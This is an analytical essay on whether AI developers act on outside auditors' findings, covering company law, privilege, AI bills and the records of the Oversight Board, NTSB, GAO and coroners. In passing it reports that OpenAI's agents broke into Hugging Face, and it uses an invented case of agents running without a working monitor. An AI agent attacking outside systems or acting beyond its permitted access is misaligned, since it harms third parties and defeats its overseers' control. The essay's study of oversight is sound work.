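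A public benefit corporation must balance its shareholders' profits against the interests of people its conduct affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Shareholders might sue to enforce this duty if the company ignored a safety finding, but Delaware allows such suits only from those who own 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The public cannot sue. At Anthropic's first closing price of $97.17, $2 million buys about 20,600 shares, which a pension fund could easily afford. The law still gives directors generous protection, because they satisfy the duty by making an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have made.

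OpenAI, by contrast, is owned only by private investors, employees with shares and the OpenAI Foundation, though Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) says it is reportedly considering a listing in 2027. The committee that will read Transluce's findings sits on the board of the foundation, which is a charity without shareholders, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California are more natural enforcers than investors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with them that this committee could require safety measures, up to halting a model's release. The committee can therefore act on a finding, and it answers to the attorneys general, who could ask why if it did not act.

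Shareholders would find it hardest to sue over xAI. SpaceX moved from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and since 2025 Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the company before they can bring suits of this kind. SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion at its offer price. If it set the minimum at 3%, a plaintiff or group of plaintiffs would need shares worth about $53 billion.

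Even if a suit succeeded, the court would measure the harm by the company's own loss, which includes harm to outsiders only to the extent that the company had to pay for it. Insurance often covers settlements, as it did at Boeing, so a director's own savings are at little risk. A lawsuit can still take years and damage a director's reputation.

Kupor is right that a board cannot safely discard an auditor's report unread, but the argument is much weaker as a reason to expect companies to fix what auditors find. The duty mostly requires directors to pay attention, so a committee can meet it by discussing every finding carefully, even if it then declines to act on most of them.

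### Reasons to avoid a record

If a written finding helps to prove that a board knew of a danger, a cautious lawyer may prefer that nobody write it down. The company can't safely avoid audits, because a board with no source of information about its main risk is in the same position as Blue Bell's board. But the company can ask for an audit too narrow to find much. A favourable report helps directors, who may rely in good faith on experts chosen with reasonable care, and who benefited from an outsider's report in both *Caremark* and *Stone*. Directors therefore have a legal reason to get an audit, but little legal reason to want a thorough one.

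Pressure can also come after the work has started. In Desai's example, an evaluator finds a serious cybersecurity hole, and the developer disputes the finding or pushes to narrow the scope. She also warns that an audit firm may judge controls it helped to design. A director who knew that the company had steered an audit away from a problem would have a weak claim to have relied on the audit in good faith, but a shareholder would first have to discover that the director knew.

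A company can also avoid a record by having its lawyers hire the auditor. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and it can extend to an expert whom a lawyer needs in order to give that advice. If the privilege applies, neither a shareholder nor an injured customer can normally obtain the report. The underlying facts are not privileged, so a plaintiff who knew enough to ask could still question engineers under oath about whether some agents ran without monitoring.

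Courts do not always accept this arrangement. After a data breach at the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. In 2020, a federal judge ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report. Capital One already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, had at first paid for the report from a business budget, and had given it to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. The judge concluded that the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any litigation.

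A claim that a safety audit under the Accord is legally privileged would have similar weaknesses. The company has publicly promised to commission the audit, and its stated purpose is to check whether controls work. If the company wants to tell customers that outsiders approved those controls, it will struggle to claim that the rest of the report is confidential legal advice. Delaware courts can also let shareholders see privileged material if the shareholders have a good enough reason, as they did in a 2014 case about alleged bribery at Walmart's Mexican business. Boards can also lose the privilege by accident. Mondaq's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* warns that recent federal decisions suggest directors may forfeit it by entering documents into a consumer AI tool. Directors of an AI company might be particularly tempted to do this with a long audit report.

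A company that can't be sure of secrecy may still keep some findings private. It can ask for findings by telephone, keep drafts with its lawyers, and ask the auditor to put only agreed points in the final report. An auditor can resist by insisting on a contract that requires a written report to the board. METR's freedom to publish most of its work at Anthropic is a stronger safeguard, because a company can hardly claim privilege over a finding already on METR's website.

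### What AI laws and bills do with a finding

A legislature could avoid much of this by requiring companies to commission audits and respond to the findings. The main AI laws and proposals differ widely on both points. The table includes the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, because it has the most developed duty to respond.

| Rule | Who receives the finding | Must the company answer? | What becomes public | Maximum penalty |
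|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | The company | No | How the company says it uses outside assessors | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations, but not for ignoring a finding |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced | The company | No | Details about the auditor | None for ignoring a finding |
| FRONTIER Act draft, yearly audit | The company, with a redacted copy for officials | No | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | $1 million per violation per day |
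| FRONTIER Act draft, licensed assessor | The company and the Commerce Department at the same time | Yes, within 14 days | Summary and redacted report within 30 days | $1 million per violation per day |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | The company, which passes available reports to the EU's AI Office | Only in its overall account of why it went ahead | A summary, where needed | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
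| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | The platform and regulators | Yes, within a month | The audit report and the answer | 6% of worldwide turnover |

Once the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, large developers must report serious safety incidents to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Schwab suggests that an incident should also trigger an outside assessment. As the law stands, an audit finding reaches the state only if the company sends it, or if the fault it describes leads to an incident that the company has to report.

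California's AB 1405 would come close to making referral-only audits a legal standard. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill as introduced, *AB 1405* (2025), the bill would set up a public register of AI auditors who carry out audits that other state laws require, but would not itself require audits or prescribe how to do them. The auditor would give the audited company a report with steps it could take to meet industry standards and state law, but the company would not have to follow them.

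The bill would also bar auditors from disclosing a company's confidential information without its written permission, except in listed situations such as a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry. Without that permission, an auditor who found a problem could not volunteer it to a regulator unless another law allowed it. The whistleblower protection in this version had a similar gap, since it covered employees who reported that the auditor, rather than the company, was breaking the rules. The bill is stronger on independence. Auditors could not have a financial interest in the company beyond what the audit required, or take a job there within 12 months of finishing.

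Another Californian bill, the 2025 version of SB 813, would have rewarded certified AI developers with a defence against some lawsuits. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify them. A developer would have had a reason to satisfy its certifier, because losing the certificate would have meant losing the defence. But people harmed by a certified developer's model would have found it harder to sue.

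Illinois goes further towards compulsory audits with SB 315, which provides for them from 2028. OpenAI's proposal for a federal law builds on the Illinois, New York and California rules and would require a yearly audit of whether a developer follows its own framework. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that such an audit would not check whether the developer's public reports were complete or too heavily redacted. It also warns Congress against overriding state laws before a federal system works, because that could leave a period with no working rules.

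The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. A signatory must tell the AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable and whether advice from outsiders, including evaluators, informed its decision to go ahead. It must also pass on evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. These disclosures give officials enough information to ask about a neglected finding, but the Code doesn't make a company answer each recommendation. A company could summarise ten findings in a paragraph without explaining why it rejected two of them.

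### The FRONTIER Act draft

The most detailed American attempt to make companies answer audit findings is Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a draft bill dated 22 July 2026. It contains two audit systems, and the weaker one applies to more companies.

Under the weaker system, a developer that trains models with more than 10^26 operations and passes certain financial thresholds must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must describe any important departures from the framework and may recommend improvements. The developer must then publish the report with redactions, but it doesn't have to say what it will do about the recommendations.

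The stronger system applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Anthropic, which had revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, clears the first threshold easily. These companies must hire an assessor licensed by the Commerce Department, who judges whether the framework and the company's practices are good enough, including for models that only the company's own staff use. The assessor reports at least every six months. If the assessor in the invented example reported the unmonitored agents on 1 March, the following steps would apply:

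- The company and the department would receive the report on the same day, so the company could not ask for changes before the government saw it.
- By 15 March the company would have to tell the assessor in writing what it had done or intended to do about each recommendation.
- Within another seven days the assessor would give a signed opinion on whether that was enough.
- By 31 March the company would have to send the department a summary of the main findings and the assessor's opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the original report.

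The department could later order another assessment to check that the company had connected the job queue. If the assessor learned that the company's account was no longer accurate, it would have seven days to report this. Most current audits don't include this kind of follow-up.

The draft requires the company to describe its actions to carry out the recommendations but has no provision for refusing with reasons, so it does not quite create a duty to comply or explain. A company could presumably answer that it planned to do nothing and say why, and the assessor would then judge that answer. The draft lists fines for failing to hire an assessor, give access, answer or publish, and for misleading the department. These fines do not directly cover failing to make a recommended change, although the department could write rules that require corrections in some circumstances.

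The standard is also loose, because a company reaches an "acceptable" level of protection if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that believes its model will cure diseases could use this standard to justify a great deal of risk.

The draft requires more than an answer from the company when an assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk. The assessor can't block anything, but must refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary can then suspend the model's development, sale or internal use, with an order that takes effect as soon as the company receives it.

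The draft also gives assessors a strong reason to put findings in writing. An assessor can lose its licence if a model it approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This rule may also encourage assessors to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, and a board that receives a long list may overlook the few recommendations that matter.

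The fine for a single continuing violation is up to $1 million a day. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $184 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the maximum fine would be around 0.5% of its daily revenue. A company might accept that cost to stay silent for a few weeks before a launch, if it didn't mind the attention, though fines for separate violations would add up.

The department would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules, and companies would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the department licensed the first one with room for clients. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the department took the full 180 days, the duty might well not start before the middle of 2028.

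### A month to answer under the Digital Services Act

The European Union already runs a comply-or-explain system for audits of technology companies. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires each to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the service meets its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks it creates for children or elections.

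The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative opinion. With either of the last two, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has one month to adopt a written "audit implementation report" setting out the measures it will take. If it does not follow a recommendation, it must justify this and describe any alternative steps it has taken to deal with the breach.

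This rule plainly prohibits only the last of the five outcomes for a finding. A platform may decline a recommendation with reasons, adopt a smaller version or set a later date, as long as it says so. It must send the audit and its answer to the European Commission and its national regulator, and publish both within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the public version, but it must give the regulators the full text and its reasons for the removals.

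Platforms published the first audits and their replies in November 2024. The public therefore knows more about these audits than about most audits of frontier models, because readers can compare a recommendation with the company's reply and do so again a year later. But a platform can still publish an unpersuasive reply or report a measure that changes little. Platforms also choose and pay their own auditors, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did. The Act limits the pressure this puts on auditors by banning fees that depend on the audit's result, restricting other business between auditor and platform, and making the platform change auditors after ten years.

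Enforcement so far gives little evidence of whether the duty to answer works. In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X, for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advertisement database and obstructing researchers. The Commission had opened the case in December 2023 and announced its preliminary findings in July 2024, four months before the first audits were published. So the case can't have started from a published audit, and the fine did not punish X for ignoring one. But the fine does show platforms that the regulator reading their answers is willing to act on the underlying breach, which probably makes them answer more carefully.

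An AI version would have to work differently. A platform's auditor measures it against duties in the Act, so a platform that rejects a recommendation must still obey the law in some other way. An AI auditor often has only the developer's own framework to measure against, and the developer can respond to an awkward finding by rewriting that framework. The FRONTIER Act draft partly addresses this by setting minimum requirements for frameworks and making developers publish a justification within 30 days of any important change.

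The other difference is that AI developers move faster. A month is a reasonable time to answer a finding about how a social network handles complaints. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about two weeks after OpenAI staff had let the suspicious run continue, and Anthropic already had a stronger model when METR's review of one of its models came out. Under the European timetable, a developer could launch a model, see how the market responds and start training the next one before the public read the finding or the reply. A deadline tied to the next launch or large training run would suit these companies better than a fixed number of days.

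## How other bodies that can only recommend have fared

Audits of frontier models have a short record, but other bodies have spent years making recommendations that recipients were free to reject. Meta's Oversight Board reviews how the company moderates posts on its platforms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies, and coroners in England and Wales investigate violent, unnatural or unexplained deaths.

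### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board is the most like an AI company's auditor of the four, because Meta, the company it reviews, set it up, pays for it and decides what to do with its advice. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018 after scandals over private data and hate speech. Meta has promised to obey the Board's rulings on whether particular posts should stay up or come down. The Board can only recommend changes to Meta's rules and systems, and Meta has promised to reply to those recommendations in public within 60 days.

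Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and can't take back money it has already committed, but it decides whether to commit more. It last did so in May 2026, extending the funding through 2028, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026).

Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations* lists the five answers that the company can give:

- **Implementing in full:** Meta agrees and will do what the Board asked.
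- **Implementing in part:** Meta agrees with the aim and will do something related.
- **Assessing feasibility:** Meta has not decided.
- **Work Meta already does:** Meta thinks that it has already dealt with the problem.
- **No further action:** Meta refuses.

Meta rarely refuses a recommendation. Of the 38 it answered between 25 July 2025 and 5 June 2026, it refused one, which asked for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content. It was implementing six in full and 13 in part, was still assessing 13, and said it already did what the other five asked.

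The Board doesn't rely on Meta's labels. Its own staff ask for proof that a change has happened, and the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the results as of 18 August 2025:

| What the Board found | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
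| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined after assessing feasibility | 12 | 4% |
| Meta declined | 34 | 11% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

The success rate depends on which responses are counted as successes. The Board's headline figure of 74% covers the first four rows, although those rows as printed add up to 77%. In December 2025, the Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* restated this as a claim that Meta "has implemented 75%" of the recommendations. Four months earlier, the Board had seen published proof of full or partial implementation for only about a third. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) gives a figure of 80% for 326 recommendations, but that includes those whose feasibility the company was still exploring.

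A company can say it is implementing a recommendation "in part" while declining the measure proposed. For years, Meta's cross-check program gave posts by prominent users extra review before the company removed them. After a whistleblower revealed the program, the Oversight Board made 32 recommendations. One was that at least two employees from different teams should take part in the final decision to add anybody to the protected list. Meta replied that involving more staff would cost too much and slow down urgent decisions. It offered regular audits of the lists and quality checks instead, and classed its answer as "implementing in part".

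Meta's reason was respectable, but a second approver can stop a favour before it happens, while an audit finds it months later, so "Declined, with an alternative" would have been a more accurate label.

A recommendation can also be marked "complete" without meeting the Board's test for it. When Meta replaced CrowdTangle, a tool that researchers and journalists used to see what was spreading on its platforms, the Board asked it to give CrowdTangle's former users access to the replacement within three weeks of applying. The test was whether at least 75% got access that quickly. Meta built a new application portal, refused on privacy grounds to share the list of former users, and closed the recommendation in the second half of 2025. In its update, Meta did not report how many had received access within three weeks.

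The Board has still achieved some substantial changes. Another cross-check recommendation addressed a backlog that left harmful posts by prominent users online for weeks or months. According to its own data, Meta cut the time to resolve 90% of new cases by 96% between late 2022 and early 2023. This must have taken real work, and it affected users whom Meta had business reasons to please.

Even easy changes don't always go through. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech without warning the Board. The Board later recommended, among other things, that Meta remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy. Meta still listed this simple edit as "assessing feasibility" in June 2026, almost a year after it first replied, presumably for political reasons.

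Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* argues that Mark Zuckerberg once saw the Board as a shield against regulation and needs it less now that he has an ally in the White House. It also criticises the Board for saying little about a series of scandals at Meta in 2025. Kate Klonick, a law professor who has studied the Board since its creation, told Platformer that the Board's funding limits its willingness to push back. She gave the Board a reluctant C but would not have abandoned the project. These are informed opinions, not measurements, though the stalled recommendation on hateful speech fits them well.

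### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB has investigated American transport accidents since 1967 and has issued over 15,800 recommendations. It can't make rules or fine anyone. It sends its recommendations to whoever could prevent the next accident, such as a regulator, airline, manufacturer or state government.

The main duty to reply falls on the Secretary of Transportation, whose department (DOT) includes the Federal Aviation Administration. Under *49 U.S.C. § 1135*, the secretary has 90 days to say whether the department will adopt all of a recommendation, adopt part of it or refuse it. The secretary must give a timetable for anything the department adopts and reasons for anything it refuses (PolicyRisk, *§1135 Secretary of Transportation's Responses to Safety Recommendations*). An internal order shortens the deadline to 30 days for urgent recommendations (DOT, 2026). The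 law doesn't impose this duty on airlines or manufacturers.

Unlike Meta's critics, the NTSB decides when a recommendation is closed, and it has a separate category for recipients who solved the problem another way. ISHN's *NTSB closes 8 safety recommendations* (2019) mentions one closed as "acceptable alternate action" and another whose recipient did more than the NTSB asked. Meta's answer about cross-check might have qualified for the first label, but the NTSB would have made that decision, not Meta.

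The NTSB has long put the acceptance rate for its recommendations at around four in five. In 2025, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, it recorded 67 closures as acceptable and nine as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 88%. That rate excludes recommendations that are still open, and a recipient that keeps promising to act can avoid being counted as unacceptable for years. The NTSB issued 131 recommendations that year, but dividing closures by that number would be meaningless because it counts each recommendation issued once and counts closures separately for each recipient.

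The best-known delay concerns positive train control, a system that stops a train automatically if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast. The NTSB began pressing for this kind of protection in 1970, after a head-on collision in Darien, Connecticut. Railways and their regulator studied the technology for decades and installed little of it. In September 2008, a commuter train in Los Angeles passed a red signal while its driver was sending text messages, and 25 people died. About a month later, Congress required the system on many main lines. It later extended the deadline, and the railways finished at the end of 2020, 50 years after the first recommendation. By then the NTSB had counted more than 150 accidents that the system could have prevented, which killed more than 300 people.

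The railways had an argument on cost, since the Federal Railroad Administration estimated in 2010 that the system would cost roughly 20 times as much as the accidents it prevented. An auditor whose recommendation remains unadopted for decades may therefore be right about the danger and still be asking for something a careful official would refuse. But the open recommendation was useful when Congress finally wanted to act, because it provided a worked-out remedy and a long list of deaths to justify it.

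A current case may follow the same course. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB made 50 recommendations a year later. Six months after that, on 27 July 2026, its chairwoman complained that many of the serious safety gaps were no closer to a solution (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*). She was advocating for her own agency's proposals, and six months is a short time to change aircraft equipment. The recipients have accepted some of the easier requests. For example, The Air Current reports that an inspector general agreed to audit the safety culture of the air traffic organisation.

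Reporting and review requirements help keep the NTSB's unadopted recommendations from being forgotten. The agency must report to Congress each year on recommendations to DOT and the Coast Guard that it closed as unacceptable, and its chair must review every open recommendation at least once every five years, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 49, §1116*.

### The Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examines how federal agencies spend money and run their programmes. It works for Congress, which has much more power than GAO does. An agency can reject GAO's recommendations, but its head must send congressional committees a written statement within 180 days on what the agency has done or plans to do.

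GAO's standard measure is the share of its recommendations that agencies have implemented after four years. It chose four years because agencies seldom act on older recommendations. The share has usually been about three-quarters. Legis1 reports a similar figure for five-year-old recommendations, with 77% implemented by January 2026. GAO's staff review the agency's evidence to decide whether a recommendation counts as implemented, and they publish the status of each one online.

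The results are much worse for the recommendations GAO considers most important. GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025) reports that the Treasury had 34 open "priority" recommendations in June 2024 and had implemented four of them about a year later. Over a similar period, NASA made no progress on its four priority recommendations, which concerned the cost of its Moon programme, cybersecurity and contracts.

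Comparing four out of 34 with 77% would be unfair to the Treasury, because the first figure covers one year and the second covers five. GAO also draws up the priority list from recommendations that agencies haven't yet implemented, so the list leaves out the quick and easy ones that they have already completed. Still, the list shows that the roughly one quarter of recommendations that aren't implemented include some of the changes GAO wanted most.

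GAO writes to the head of each agency about these priorities, and Congress hears about them too. GAO reports that in fiscal year 2025 its officials testified 46 times before 31 committees and subcommittees, and that it made 1,833 new recommendations. When agencies draft their first reply to a recommendation, they know that a committee can question the agency's head about neglecting it, attach conditions to the agency's budget or write the recommendation into law.

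### Coroners in England and Wales

Coroners have a stronger formal rule than any of the other three bodies, but much weaker follow-up. If an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report to any person or organisation that may be able to reduce it, such as a hospital, a prison or a government department. The recipient has 56 days to reply but may ask for longer. It must describe what it has done or will do, or explain why it proposes no action, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Response to a Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2022). The Chief Coroner normally publishes both the report and the reply.

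Many recipients seem not to have replied. In *Preventable Deaths Involving Medicines*, France and colleagues (2023) reviewed reports from about a decade and found that roughly half of the expected replies were missing. *The limits of PFD Reports*, by the law firm Hill Dickinson, cites research in which 62% of reports on maternal deaths had no response, and adds that some replies arrive late or say too little.

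In January 2025, the Chief Coroner began publishing the names of those who had not replied to coroners' reports, calling inclusion on the list a "badge of dishonour". The first list covered 2024 and had 37 names, 17 of them in healthcare, according to Ashfords' *Dodging the 'badge of dishonour'* (2025). Coroners issue several hundred reports a year, so the official count is far below half.

Part of the gap probably comes from how missing replies were counted. Researchers looked for replies on the judiciary's website, where some may never have appeared, while the official lists include only replies that coroners' offices have confirmed as missing. Recipients may also have become more careful after the Chief Coroner announced in September 2024 that she planned to name those who didn't reply. Nobody has established how much of the gap each of these explains, but the threat of being named hasn't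 worked on everyone. The first entry in the latest list, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026), is for a reply due on 12 January 2026 that had still not arrived by the end of June.

There is no official figure for how many recommendations recipients have implemented, because nobody is responsible for checking. The coroner has no further role after sending the report, as Community Living's *Reducing risks of further deaths* points out. A hospital can meet its legal duty by replying within 56 days with a promise of new training, even if it never runs the training, and the failure may go unnoticed until another coroner investigates a death.

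### What seems to make the difference

| Body | Deadline to reply | Who judges whether the change has happened | Follow-up | Main outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight Board | 60 days | The Board and Meta, separately | The Board's staff ask for proof | Press, campaigners, fear of regulation |
| NTSB | 90 days, for the Secretary of Transportation | The NTSB | Public status, yearly report to Congress | Congress, victims' families |
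| GAO | 180 days | GAO | Public status, letters, testimony | Congress's control of budgets |
| Coroners | 56 days | Nobody | Lists of missing replies | Bereaved families, press |

All four publish, so publicity can't explain why their results differ so much. Publicity also seems to have little effect by itself. Coroners' reports describe how particular people died and name the organisation that could have helped, yet coroners have had the most trouble getting replies. Most of their reports attract little attention outside the local press, and a hospital trust doesn't lose patients to a competitor because of one.

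Follow-up seems to matter more than whether the law requires a reply. Meta answers the Board because it voluntarily promised to, while a statute requires recipients of coroners' reports to respond. But Meta deals with the Board every month, and the Board's staff record every answer, whereas an organisation that receives a coroner's report may not hear from that coroner again for years. Meta may also reply on time because an answer such as "assessing feasibility" requires almost nothing of it.

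Publicity and follow-up were not enough to bring about expensive changes. The NTSB publicly pressed for automatic train protection for decades, and the railways installed it when a law forced them to. Agencies act slowly on GAO's priority recommendations even though Congress is watching. Cheap changes mostly go through under any of these systems, but Meta's long delay in deciding whether to drop one word from a policy suggests that embarrassment and politics can also hold up a change.

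The four bodies differ in nearly every respect, so comparing them can't show which features cause which outcomes. The change in the coroners' system comes closest to a test, because the duty to reply stayed the same while the Chief Coroner began to name those who ignored it. Counting missing replies the same way before and after January 2025 would show whether naming them worked.

### Why a high acceptance rate can mislead

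Three of these bodies can claim that recipients accept about three-quarters or more of their recommendations. A company with a similar acceptance rate for its auditor's recommendations would surely advertise it, but the rate may mean little.

A body can raise the share of its recommendations that are adopted by asking for less. Nobody has shown that the NTSB or GAO does this deliberately, and the NTSB's 50 recommendations after the Washington collision don't suggest that it held back. But an auditor learns over the years what its recipient will accept, and may come to regard anything else as unrealistic. The Oversight Board describes its dealings with Meta as "continuous advocacy and negotiation". A recipient can also limit the requests directly, as OpenAI did when it restricted METR to recommendations that it could finish in 14 business days.

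The acceptance rate also weights every recommendation equally. Suppose an auditor makes 100 recommendations, 80 easy and 20 hard, and the company accepts 95% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. It accepts 76 + 4 = 80, a rate of 80%. If each hard recommendation would prevent ten times as much harm as an easy one, carrying out all 100 would prevent 80 + 200 = 280 units of harm, while carrying out the accepted ones would prevent 76 + 40 = 116 units, or 41%. METR's total for gpt-oss has the same weakness.

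Even full adoption of a recommendation may prevent very little. Meta began to label AI-generated content in 2024 after the Board recommended it. During 29 days that October, users saw labels on more than 360 million items on Facebook and clicked for more information on about six million of them, or 1.7%. On Instagram, they clicked on 13 million out of 330 million, or about 4%. A label may help someone who never clicks on it, but these figures don't measure whether anyone was less deceived. Meta also relaxed its ban on calling certain people "shaheed", an Arabic word often translated as "martyr", and the Board found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. The Board wanted to allow more speech, so this is closer to a measure of success. But it compared two periods without a control group, and news from the Middle East could easily have changed how often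 people used the word.

GAO has gone furthest in measuring results. It estimates how much money its work saves the government, and its total for fiscal year 2025 was $62.7 billion. An auditor of AI models can't easily do the same, since its best result is an accident that doesn't happen. It could still check whether a fault it reported is gone. In the invented example, an auditor who samples the monitor's logs after the repair learns much more than one who only records that the company accepted the recommendation.

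### Which lessons apply to AI companies

An auditor of AI developers can state in advance what would count as success, as the Oversight Board did when it asked Meta to admit 75% of applicants within three weeks. Meta closed the recommendation anyway, but readers can see which test it avoided. It also helps if the auditor, rather than the company, decides when a recommendation is complete. Even when replies are mandatory, somebody needs to chase them, since coroners went without many of the replies they were legally owed.

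The success rates of these four bodies don't apply to most referral-only auditors of AI companies, because all four can publish their recommendations without the recipient's consent and most of those auditors can't. Anyone can compare a recommendation to Meta with Meta's response and see whether it was weakened, but when an AI company weakens a confidential recommendation, only the auditor knows outside the company, and it may have signed an agreement not to tell. Recipients probably behave better when they expect the public to read their answers, so even the coroners' record may be too optimistic a guide to what happens to confidential findings. METR is closer to these four bodies than most auditors are, because it can publish most of its work at Anthropic.

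The three public bodies also have legal powers to obtain evidence. The NTSB can issue subpoenas, coroners can compel witnesses, and GAO has a statutory right to agencies' records. The Oversight Board depends on Meta to answer its questions and says it never gets as much access as it would like, a problem that evaluators of frontier models also face.

The NTSB also differs from AI auditors in who receives its advice. Many of its most important recommendations go to regulators, and a regulator that agrees can require every airline to make the same change at once, so no airline loses business by spending the money first. An AI company that receives a similar finding can bind only itself, and it may worry that its competitors will launch while it makes repairs. The NTSB's record is therefore better evidence of how governments respond to recommendations than of how competing companies do.

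Investigations by the NTSB and coroners also begin with deaths. Grieving families testify, journalists return to the story on anniversaries, and legislators find it hard to call the danger theoretical. An AI auditor is supposed to find the fault before anyone gets hurt, when nobody outside the company has a reason to demand a repair. OpenAI's changes after its agents attacked Hugging Face followed the usual pattern in transport, where the accident itself is much of the reason people agree to make changes.

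Finally, these systems are slow. GAO waits four years before it judges an agency. That is reasonable for an accounting system at the Treasury, but an AI model that an auditor had criticised would probably be several generations out of date by then.

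## How to design a referral-only audit body

Desai points out that the White House Accord does not define who may audit or what independence requires, so two companies could both keep its promise of an outside audit with assessments of very different rigour. Anyone founding an audit body has to settle these questions in a charter that sets out what the auditor may do and what the company must do in return. The company still makes the final decision, but a good charter makes it much harder to suppress a finding.

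### Appointment, pay and dismissal

The quickest option is for the chief executive to choose and pay the auditor, but the auditor then reports on the work of the person who hired them. A board committee has less to hide, though it will probably ask the executives which auditors are competent. Several developers could also pay into a shared fund that assigns auditors at random from an approved list. This guards best against companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and random assignment was part of the system that made auditors in Gujarat more honest. However, a company may get an auditor it distrusts and then share less information. The company should therefore be able to object to a candidate, but only on grounds listed in the charter.

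The fund should collect several years' fees in advance, so that no company can cut the auditor's pay after a bad report. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards alternatives to direct payment by clients by the end of 2026, before the market grows much further around that arrangement.

Dismissal matters as much as pay, because an auditor on a short contract can lose the next one without explanation. A single three-year term removes that threat, though it sometimes means keeping a mediocre auditor for all three years. The charter can allow earlier dismissal for listed causes, such as a leak. US securities rules are a useful precedent, since they require a listed company that changes its financial auditor to announce this within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements with that auditor. The outgoing auditor then writes a letter stating whether the company's account is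 right.

### What the auditor examines

Neither the company nor the auditor should set the scope alone. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) explains that the head of internal audit proposes a plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. An outside auditor could agree a yearly plan with the board committee in the same way. The auditor should also be able to ask for more later and publish any refusals, as under Transluce's terms with OpenAI.

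Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it (such as logs and access controls) and of governance, meaning who can approve or stop a release. Model audits need the scarcest experts and interfere most with launches, and their conclusions go out of date fastest. Governance audits cost the least, and their conclusions last longest. A new body with little money should probably start with systems and governance, where faults are easier to demonstrate. It will have little to say about how dangerous the models are, so somebody else must test them.

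A yearly audit is too slow by itself. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, which would mean about three releases between audits. The charter should therefore also require checks after events such as a new model release or a serious incident.

### Who receives the finding

An executive who receives a finding can order a repair the same day, but the repair may delay that executive's own launch. A safety officer will understand the finding better but often reports to that executive. Members of an independent board committee have the least reason to hide the finding, but they work part-time and may not meet for months.

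The literature on internal audit favours reporting to the board. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) describes internal audit as a unit independent of senior management that reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. It is the last of three "lines" in a widely used model of risk management: the staff who build and run the products manage the risks, a second group advises and challenges them, and internal audit tells the board whether both are doing their jobs. External auditors are more independent than internal ones.

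In the invented company, the engineers who run the agents belong to the first line and the team that built the monitor belongs to the second. Neither group would want to tell the board that the monitor misses one agent in eight. The Accord makes the division between the lines less clear. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the internal team that checks the controls must also make sure the company deals with any problem, which gives the team some reason to call a fault fixed.

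A separate internal audit unit could help outsiders by following up after they leave and by giving worried employees someone to talk to. Schuett warns that it also slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on its staff's ability. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed arrangement, in which an in-house head of audit brings in outside specialists. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that risk management works, but does not specify who.

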